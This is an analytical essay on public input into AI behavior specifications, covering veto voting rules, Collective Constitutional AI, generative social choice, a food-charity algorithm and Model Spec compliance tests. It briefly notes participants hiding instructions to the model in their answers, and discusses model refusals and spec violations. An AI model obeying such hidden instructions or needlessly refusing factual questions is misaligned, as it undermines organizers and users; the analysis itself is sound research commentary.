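| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The Disapproval Veto Core did especially badly in the political elections, where the least popular candidate it permitted typically had the approval of 4% of voters. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither kind of mistake and permitted about as many options as the 50% threshold. On CoVal, the least popular answer it permitted typically had 80% approval.

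The Approval-Weighted Veto Core's perfect record follows from its definition, so the tests mainly show how often the simpler rules go wrong. On CoVal, a plain majority vote overrode a cohesive minority in about 16% of cases. The researchers had discarded questions on which nobody flagged an answer, so the figure for all questions would be lower. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, they had to use a formula to infer what people would find acceptable, for instance by assuming that a country approves of its top 20% of policies. They did not ask people in any of the tests whether they would accept the resulting limits.

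Dong and colleagues propose a further filter for cases in which one option is clearly better. It compares options in pairs, giving an option a point for each person who accepts it but not its rival, and for each person who rejects both but ranks it higher. The filter keeps only the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If everyone approves of some option, only options with unanimous approval survive. That suits kidney allocation, where the hospital has to pick a recipient, and the filter narrowed the candidates almost to one. It is harder to defend for a chatbot, which shouldn't be forbidden to tell a bedtime story that 99% of people find acceptable just because 100% accept another one.

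### Prejudice, refusals and exaggeration

Under a veto rule, the result depends on how strongly a group objects to a behavior, relative to its other choices, but not on its reasons. Suppose the ten behaviors concern family life and three people give last place to "answers questions about a gay couple's wedding like any other wedding". Both veto cores block that behavior, just as they blocked automatic referral. Song's argument that a majority has no democratic authority to remove equal rights also applies to a minority with a veto. Organizers would have to settle those rights before the vote and keep them off the ballot, which gives much power to whoever decides what counts as a right.

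Forbidding a behavior can also hurt the people who need it. If three people in ten rank a frank answer about drug overdoses last and it is blocked, a user may die without it. This objection is weaker when the ballot includes refusals, because people who want the information can veto those too. If another four people rank "refuses to discuss drugs" last, the veto cores block both the refusal and the frank answer. The remaining option might be an answer that gives the facts along with a number to call. Vetoes from both sides can lead a group to options that everyone can tolerate, but only if someone has put such an option on the ballot.

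Dong and colleagues assume that people vote honestly. The three people who rank automatic referral fifth have a reason not to, because they could block it by ranking it last. This becomes more tempting the more people know about the rule. Asking voters for their reasons would help expose some of the exaggeration, though a determined group can invent reasons too.

Group-aware consensus is less open to exaggeration because it ignores rankings, but it leaves out the questions people most need to settle. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used it to choose principles for a language model. The opinion groups didn't agree on a statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, or on one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither became a principle. The model will still have to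 answer questions on which liberty and welfare conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

A filter like this is useful for finding statements that can go into a specification straight away, but that doesn't mean the rest can be left out. A developer could publish the rejected statements with each group's votes, and send the most consequential ones to a citizens' assembly or turn them into specific behaviors that people can veto.

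### Who draws up the options and the groups

Both veto cores measure a group's objection to an option by the share of options the group prefers to it, so the result depends on which other options are included. The three people in the earlier example rank automatic referral last and prefer 9/10 of the options to it. If an organizer adds three outrageous behaviors that they dislike even more, such as helping the user plan the shooting, that share falls to 9/13, or 69%. The Disapproval Veto Core then permits automatic referral, although nobody has changed their mind about it. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core permits it only once the organizer has added six such behaviors in total.

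Adding one option can give every voter a veto. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, one person in a group of ten can block a behavior alone only if they prefer more than 90% of the options to it. With ten behaviors, nobody can do this, because a person's last choice has nine behaviors ranked above it, which is exactly 90%. With eleven, each person can block their last choice. Dong and colleagues describe a ballot where this produces a bad result. Each of ten people most dislikes a different behavior, and they all disapprove of the eleventh. Each of the first ten behaviors has nine approvals, but the person who most dislikes it can block it. The Disapproval Veto Core therefore permits only the behavior everyone disapproves of, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core permits nothing. Dong and colleagues accept that a weaker form of protection, which would allow the ten popular behaviors, might be better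 in such a case.

A chatbot has too many possible replies to list, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the share of options with the probability that a language model generates a statement the group prefers. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary of a debate 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. Any group with more than 1% of the population can block the insult if all its members prefer the neutral summaries. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities and designed to ignore copies of the same option. If voters see 99 neutral statements as interchangeable, the method counts them as one, and a slight majority that prefers the insult can get it chosen.

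Chooi and colleagues prove that a modest sample of statements and voters is enough to find a statement that nearly satisfies the veto condition. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many queries. In tests with simulated opinions, statements that a language model wrote as common ground usually came close to satisfying the condition, but they did much worse when the model hadn't been adapted to the population.

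The result now depends on the model's probabilities instead of a list of options, so whoever sets up the model has the power the organizer had before. If the model produced mostly extreme statements, a moderately offensive one would be hard to block. Chooi and colleagues say that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest prompting the model to write from the viewpoints of randomly chosen members of the population. That is a sensible starting point, though people would need to see a sample of the output to judge whether it was fair.

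A statement's group-aware consensus score depends on how participants are grouped. A statement that 86% of every group supports scores 0.74 if there are two groups but 0.55 if there are four, so it would pass Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.723 in the first case and fail in the second. They chose that cut-off only so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two easier to compare. The score also protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If wheelchair users are spread across the groups, their shared objection to a statement will hardly lower its score. A veto core could detect that objection if enough wheelchair users took part.

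A plain threshold avoids all these problems, so it is worth reporting next to any more elaborate result. If a veto core blocks a behavior with 90% approval or allows one with 30%, someone should look at the ballot before acting on the result.

### One rule for everyone, or several

People who disagree about a limit may not need to settle on one if each can choose their own setting. For example, one adult can get blunt answers about alcohol while another avoids the subject. Whether a limit can vary depends mostly on who bears the consequences. There is little reason to impose one rule when the consequences fall on the user who picks the setting, but anyone else affected needs protection whatever the user prefers, such as a classmate whose voice a companion chatbot could imitate. Severity also matters, because even an adult may choose a setting in a crisis that they would never choose otherwise.

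A permissible set combines the two kinds of rule. The public decides which options are allowed, and users or communities choose among them. OpenAI's Model Spec already has this structure, but the company decides which rules users can change. The public could vote on that decision instead. For example, "adults may turn off warnings about drugs" and "nobody may turn off warnings about drugs" could be two options on the same ballot, and people who expect either one to harm them could try to block it.

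In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find several agreements in one population. Each person rates the options against a list of values, says how much each value matters, and sets a limit on how far they will compromise. In one of their examples, four friends compare driving alone with sharing a car in terms of power, tradition and safety. The software connects people with similar views and moves their positions closer together step by step. It breaks a connection when an agreement would take someone past their limit. People end up in groups, each with an agreement that its members can accept.

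Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from a public consultation and from the European Values Study, a large survey. The method's agreements matched people's own views substantially better than a single agreement for everyone did. This result was close to inevitable, because several agreements can nearly always fit a divided population better than one. The measure also counts only how far each person had to move from their own views, and ignores how one group's rule affects other groups. That hardly matters for settings such as tone, but for police referrals it would miss most of what people disagree about.

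Unlike individual settings, a community's rules also apply to members who had little say in them. A religious school might want its chatbot to refuse questions about sexuality, and most parents might agree. But the pupil who most needs an answer has little say in the rule and cannot easily change schools. Letting communities set different rules protects them from the rest of society, but some limits have to protect members from their own community, and those limits need to be the same everywhere. A reasonable common rule would let the school restrict the subject but require the chatbot to tell any pupil in distress where to find help outside the school.

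### A slate of statements

All of these rules need options to vote on, and in the examples so far, organizers or a language model supplied them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that produces written options from people's own opinions and guarantees that groups are represented in proportion to their size. It produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, each representing an equal share of the population.

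With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents n/k people. The process works as follows:

1. People describe their views in their own words and rate a few example statements.
2. A language model looks for a new statement that some group of n/k people would all rate highly. Among the candidates, the process picks the one for which the least satisfied member of such a group is happiest.
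3. The statement joins the slate, and the n/k people who like it most drop out of the calculation.
4. The process repeats with everyone who is left until the slate has *k* statements.

Fish and colleagues call the guarantee balanced justified representation. It means that no group of at least n/k people would all rate another statement, including one nobody has written yet, at or above some level while each rates their own assigned statement below that level. They prove that the process always meets this standard if the language model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Real models do neither. In the researchers' tests, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale, although the model put pairs of ratings in the right order about 87% of the time.

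Researchers tried the process on abortion policy. One hundred Americans described their views, and the process produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. In this second sample, 84 people felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

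Part of that success comes from the assignment, which matches people with statements they like. Giving all the opinions to the same language model and asking for five statements worked nearly as well, with 78 people rating their assigned statement "excellent" or "exceptional". The more elaborate process had a clearer advantage on proportionality. The largest group with a shared complaint against its slate had five members, compared with nine for the simpler method. Breaking the guarantee would have taken a group of 20.

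A fixed number of statements can also mislead readers about how common each view is. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each makes the two opinions look equally common. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) instead limit the slate's total length and divide the words in proportion to how many people hold each view, so the nine get 90% of them. Their software, PROSE, works from ordinary text such as drug reviews or comments on Polis. On four sets of opinions, its slates had higher average satisfaction scores than those from four other methods, including directly asking a language model for a slate. However, a language model predicted these scores, and none of the people who wrote the reviews and comments rated the slates.

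Before a vote, a slate can ensure that the ballot includes the options each large group would have written for itself, but it cannot serve as a limit on its own. Five contradictory statements about abortion would give a chatbot no usable instructions, and a statement that represents a fifth of the population may horrify the rest. Chooi and colleagues similarly note that a slate can satisfy minorities even if none of its statements is common ground. Fish and colleagues had previously used the process to summarize American views on how far chatbots should adapt to each user. A developer could turn such a slate into five candidate rules, add some compromises, and let people approve, rank and veto them.

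An organizer who controls the language model could still leave a group out, intentionally or through bias, and participants could hide instructions to the model in their answers. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants vote on both the slate and statements that other participants wrote. If one of those statements would better represent every member of a group of at least n/k participants, as the guarantee defines it, the organizers reject the slate and run the process again.

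## Three systems built with public input

The experiments with slates and vetoes ended with a written list. Three other projects went further. One used people's views to shape software that distributes donated food, another to train a language model, and the third to shape OpenAI's Model Spec. In each project, the organizers made many decisions of their own between asking the first question and finishing the product.

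### An algorithm for a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks an organization to receive the food, such as a pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day in the late 2010s, a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose whichever organization was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted software that would save work and spread the food more fairly.

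Food donors are often in wealthy areas, so sending food to the nearest organization keeps drives short but neglects poorer neighborhoods. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. They built a small model of each participant's priorities, and the models voted on every donation.

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers took volunteers in the order they replied, while keeping a mix of organizations. This produced 23 models, representing three staff members, eight recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteer drivers (one of them a couple who took part together). All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they seldom know how it reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke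 for them instead. Those staff know their clients well, but they also have an interest in getting food for their own organizations.

The researchers also decided which factors the models could use. They chose eight that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, including travel time, the local poverty rate, and the number of weeks since an organization last received food. They left out the type of organization because it might suggest the race, gender or age of its clients and invite prejudice. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody could vote to put shelters ahead of pantries.

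Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented organizations. Training then found the weights that best fit the answers, much as a reward model learns scores from annotators' choices:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *β* is the weight the participant gives it. Suppose a driver's weights are −2 for travel time, 3 for poverty and 0 for everything else. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.3 scores 0.5. A distant pantry with 0.8 on both factors scores 0.8, so this driver's model ranks it higher. Participants could see these weights on a graph, which makes the model much easier to check than the language-model agents that Anthis and colleagues tested.

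In a second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen of them later looked at their rule and the model learned from their comparisons, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their handwritten rule.

The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One staff member's handwritten rule favored poor neighborhoods, while her comparisons favored short drives. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought travel time mattered more in practice. The director of a shelter and pantry chose his handwritten rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions and his learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case judgments. His choice supports Edelman and colleagues' view that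 a record of someone's preferences can miss what the person values.

### How the models voted

For each donation, every model ranked all eligible organizations, and the software combined the rankings with a Borda count. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, so the researchers averaged the weights participants suggested. They divided each group's votes equally among its models.

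| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Drivers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

These weights can change the result. Suppose three organizations could take a donation: one nearby, one at a medium distance, and one far away in a poor neighborhood. The staff models rank them in that order. The models of recipient organizations and donors rank them in the opposite order, and the drivers' models put the medium-distance one first and the nearby one last. With two points for first place and one for second, the medium-distance organization wins the weighted vote with 119 points, against 92 for the nearby one and 89 for the distant one. If all 23 models had equal votes, the distant organization would win with 34 points, ahead of the medium-distance one with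 29.

Participants gave the staff the most influence because the staff know the whole operation, but the charity had started the project partly to correct its dispatchers' habits. Eight people left before choosing between their two models, so the researchers used the models learned from their first comparisons. About a fifth of the votes therefore came from models that participants had never confirmed.

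The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve organizations, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each group, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Most participants liked having a person in charge who might have information the software lacked. The twelve often included no group's first choice, as expected from a rule that rewards broad acceptability. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too.

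Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organization gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations reaching the least-served half of organizations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

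Choosing organizations at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so the more equal shares are not evidence for public participation. Sending food to poorer areas over shorter distances is a more impressive result. But the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one the staff designed alone, and almost any systematic rule might have beaten busy dispatchers working from memory. A replay also cannot show whether the organizations would have accepted the food or drivers would have signed up.

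The clearest benefit of participation was that people learned about each other. Staff members discovered that they had been following different rules, with some favoring medium-sized organizations and others large ones. They had also assumed that drivers cared mostly about short trips, but several drivers' models showed otherwise. All the participants said the process made the algorithm seem fairer, though one driver trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

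*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites the design and suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from models that different groups contribute. Its research team assembled and ran the test systems centrally, so the vote remains a proposal.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

A charity's algorithm ranks a few hundred organizations on a handful of factors, but a chatbot has to respond to almost anything. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a modified version of Polis to ask American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. Huang and colleagues call the method Collective Constitutional AI and are unusually open about how many decisions they made themselves.

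| Step | Result | What the organizers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 people, balanced by age, gender, income and region | To screen out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Opening statements | 21 examples for the first participants to vote on | Which views to include; Anthropic's own principles inspired seven |
| Participation | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | To require 30 votes from each person before they could add a statement |
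| Moderation | 275 statements left | Which statements were duplicates, hateful, unclear or irrelevant |
| Selection | Statements containing 95 ideas | To match the number of ideas in Anthropic's list |
| Merging and rewording | A list of instructions for training | Which statements meant the same thing |

The screening followed a pilot in which people who didn't know the subject gave poor data. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screening may have excluded a large part of the public, including people who could still be affected by the answers chatbots give others.

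Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements, many of them repetitive or meaningless. The organizers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything, and changing its principles could not give it one. They were technically correct, but the statement raised the question of whether to report, which OpenAI's reviewers would face two years later over the Tumbler Ridge account. The project covered only the model's behavior, so it had no way to pass on views about company policy.

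Huang and colleagues kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, then merged similar ones so that an idea submitted by two people wouldn't count twice. Anthropic's own list repeats ideas, and the word "harmless" appears six times. Repetition gives an idea more weight in training, so the two lists differ in emphasis as well as content. The public list also gives the same weight to a statement that nearly everyone supported and one that barely passed the cut-off. Huang and colleagues considered using the more popular principles more often in training, which would have preserved some of these differences in support.

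Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes the meaning slightly, because the more respectful of two responses might still fail the original standard.

### How much the participants agreed

To measure disagreement over a statement, Huang and colleagues used a simple index:

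polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

Statements score from 0, if everyone votes the same way, to 1, if votes split evenly. The median score was 0.25, which a statement gets if 85% agree and 10% disagree. Huang and colleagues conclude that the public has a good deal of common ground on how chatbots should behave.

That conclusion is probably too optimistic. Participants voted on general principles without seeing examples of a chatbot following them. People who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may still disagree about whether a particular answer is biased. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend showing participants examples of a model's behavior.

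About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of an issue. It also asked for answers that are easy to understand and adaptable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically mention. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behavior, such as friendliness, while Anthropic's list focused more on avoiding bad behavior.

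### What the public's model did differently

Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests. Human raters also compared their responses, and the last two rows of the table show the results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

| Test | Model trained on the public's list | Model trained on Anthropic's list |
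|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the last row measures. Its text calls the measure harmlessness, which would make the model trained on Anthropic's list safer. Its table labels the same numbers "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result, and in one sentence it describes the gap as a difference in helpfulness. The description of the test fits "harmlessness" best. Whichever label is correct, a gap of 22 Elo points is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

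The largest benefit was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Huang and colleagues think the principle about accessibility may explain the comparatively large improvement on disability. The emphasis on objectivity may have helped with the rest, since an objective answer to such a question is often that there isn't enough information. But only one model was trained on each list, so chance is hard to rule out, and none of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its principles.

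The public's model also gave survey answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the political opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model more often declining to give an opinion. If they are right, a developer who measured success by how closely a model's opinions match the population's would wrongly count this result as a failure, because people can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

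The public's model was more forthcoming on matters of fact. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Both models declined to help when asked about legalizing murder, but the public's model was more likely to argue against the idea than refuse to discuss it. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the lists, so the results do not show how often an ordinary user would notice a difference.

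In March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's comparison with public rankings

OpenAI started from responses instead of principles. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people that had already led to some changes. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion.

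The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses, gave reasons, and rated criteria for a good answer. Ranking specific responses avoids the vagueness of general principles, because a participant who wants "balance" has to pick the response that provides it.

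OpenAI chose the topics. A language model wrote the requests, based on parts of the Model Spec that OpenAI considered open to opinion, such as fairness, political views, erotica and empathy. The topics did not include what OpenAI does with conversations that its monitoring flags.

OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Model Spec and ranks the same four responses according to it. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. If agreement means ranking a pair of responses the same way, a typical participant differed from the ranker on roughly one of the six possible pairs. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

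The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the document than it appears. The Model Spec leaves a lot to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its ranker had been trained on human preference data before it was given the text. Its agreement with participants may therefore be partly due to that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec would help separate the two effects. The figure is also an average, so it does not show whether everyone disagrees occasionally or a few people disagree nearly always.

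### From disagreements to proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree with participants more often. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it, or didn't address it.

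The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But the automated method can process hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than a researcher could read. It is partly circular, because the same ranker is used to identify a problem and to check whether new wording has fixed it. An amendment could succeed because it suits the way one model interprets text, and OpenAI warns that a different model might produce different results.

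OpenAI staff then weighed the drafts against safety policy, planned products and risks that the study couldn't measure. In its report on the study, OpenAI notes that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, reproduces one of the changes that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new text clarifies this rule more than it changes it, specifying that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience and that the same rule applies to every topic, including a named politician or party.

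The same summary describes two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because the same ability could be used to target millions of voters individually. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had previously said it intended to allow this, but it postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

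Both decisions are defensible. Participants saw one request at a time, so a tailored campaign message looked harmless because they didn't have to consider the effect of a million of them. They also judged erotica without considering how to keep it from children. However, OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and asked them again, as a deliberative poll would. Participants might well have changed their minds, and the refusal would then have had public support. Instead, the staff who knew about the risks decided, and participants never heard the case against their proposals.

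Participants also never checked the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. A check would have been fairly easy, since 685 of them returned for another study.

### Asking people for their criteria

That later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the criteria that participants had written and rated in the first round. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the chatbot must avoid this) to 10 (it must do this). On universal basic income, for instance, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides and another was to take a clear position. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Dong and colleagues used part of this dataset to test their veto rules.

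Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four popular criteria for each request, which are supposed to be compatible. A language model did much of the selection, with human review. The selected criteria can still conflict. For a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion requires the chatbot to stay neutral and not express opinions, while another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The shorter version also tends to reflect the dominant views in the sample, as Hitzig and colleagues point out, so it may leave out a minority's strongest objection.

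To test whether the criteria predict what people want, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores better predicted the group's combined ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

Written criteria are useful mainly because people can argue about them. If a model loses points for not encouraging a parent to express unconditional love, a critic can object to that criterion, remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for research and auditing, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They do not link the data to any change in the Model Spec.

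### Who writes the current documents

Company employees still write the main behavior specifications. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lists five Anthropic employees as authors, Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, and also credits several Claude models. Anthropic does not present it as the product of a public vote, and legal critics question whether a company should write such a document at all.

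The new constitution also has a different form. Anthropic's earlier one was a list, so the company could have added a popular statement as another line. The new one is a long text that explains how values fit together, and it has no obvious place for such a line. But it does address conflicts between principles, which the 2023 experiment left to the model. A new public process would have to ask about those conflicts directly, for instance by having people decide when honesty should give way to kindness and explain why.

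OpenAI takes a similar view of what a specification is for. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, it asks writers to sharpen disagreements instead of hiding them behind agreeable language. Selecting statements for group-aware consensus tends to hide disagreements, because it favors vague statements. OpenAI's staff also report that they often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. Members of the public might do the same, but neither company's experiment gave them the chance to discuss a draft.

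OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026, and reorganized it around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people act for themselves, and take care over the circumstances of anyone it affects. OpenAI says that it writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). People who are affected but don't use the product have no role in that arrangement. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Style rules have little authority within the Model Spec, so they were among the rules OpenAI had been most willing to change in response to public input.

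In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The public studies could help, because they produced hundreds of requests on which people disagree, along with people's reasons.

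Microsoft's code of conduct for its models is at an earlier stage. The company published a draft in September 2026 that puts human control first. According to THE Journal's report that month, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. A public consultation could still change the text before any model is trained on it.

Consultation would be more useful if participants could find out what happened to their suggestions. OpenAI set a good precedent in 2025 by publishing proposals it rejected as well as those it adopted. If companies did this with every revision, and identified the passages that came from public input, outsiders could check whether that input had changed any important rules or only their wording.

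## Why AI systems are hard to supervise after release

If a company rewrites a line of its behavior specification to match what the public asked for in a consultation, the people who took part still can't tell whether the model behaves any differently. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organization GovAI, Chan warns that a developer could respond to public input by changing the document without changing the model. Even a developer that means to keep its word has trouble finding out what its system does across millions of private conversations.

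### The gap between the rule and the behavior

A written rule leaves many cases open. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum that omits evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. OpenAI's Model Spec requires factual accuracy. It is unclear whether a curriculum breaks that rule if it contains no false statements but leaves out two well-established theories.

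The example comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. Three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The OpenAI judge, o3, was one of those five and had written about a third of the requests. In this example, one judge accepted the curriculum and another rejected it. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed on a little over half.

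Rules can also conflict. Under the Model Spec, a model should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold some dangerous information. If a risky question might come from a genuine researcher, the model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by checking where the five models disagreed. The judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. When five very different answers all fail, the problem is probably in the Model Spec itself. The requests were meant to be difficult, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

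Even after training, models don't always follow their company's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used each company's own model to judge whether that company's models complied with its rules. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers chose prompts ranging from easy to hard, so these results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use either. Google's figure is the least informative because it is based on 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan finds it unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

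A low score can also mean that the rule is bad. The Model Spec at the time called for a disclaimer and generic advice in an emergency. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, which was a better answer than the rule allowed, and the judges marked them down for it.

OpenAI published its own measurements in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes 596 short test conversations covering every section of the Model Spec that applies to text. In one, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The developer's instruction has more authority, so the model passes only if it writes one. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

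Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs. A model that fails only on suicide risk could outscore one that fails only on tone. The tests also held older models to rules written after their training. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. Human reviewers checked the grading instructions, which reduces the risk of favoritism, but adding a second grader from another company would have been a simple precaution. Like the Model Spec Ranker, the grader may interpret ambiguous rules in its own way.

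When a model breaks a rule, outsiders also can't tell whether the model is faulty or the rule describes behavior planned for a later model. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. It could remove most of this confusion by marking the passages that its models do not yet follow. Chan points out that a company under pressure from public compliance scores may make its rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. A score is therefore worth comparing with the previous year's only if the rules are at least as demanding.

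### Changes after release

A chatbot's answer depends on more than the trained model. The company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation and users usually don't see. The product may also supply memories of earlier conversations, the user's standing instructions, and tools such as web search or access to email. A change to any of these can change the answer, even if the model stays the same.

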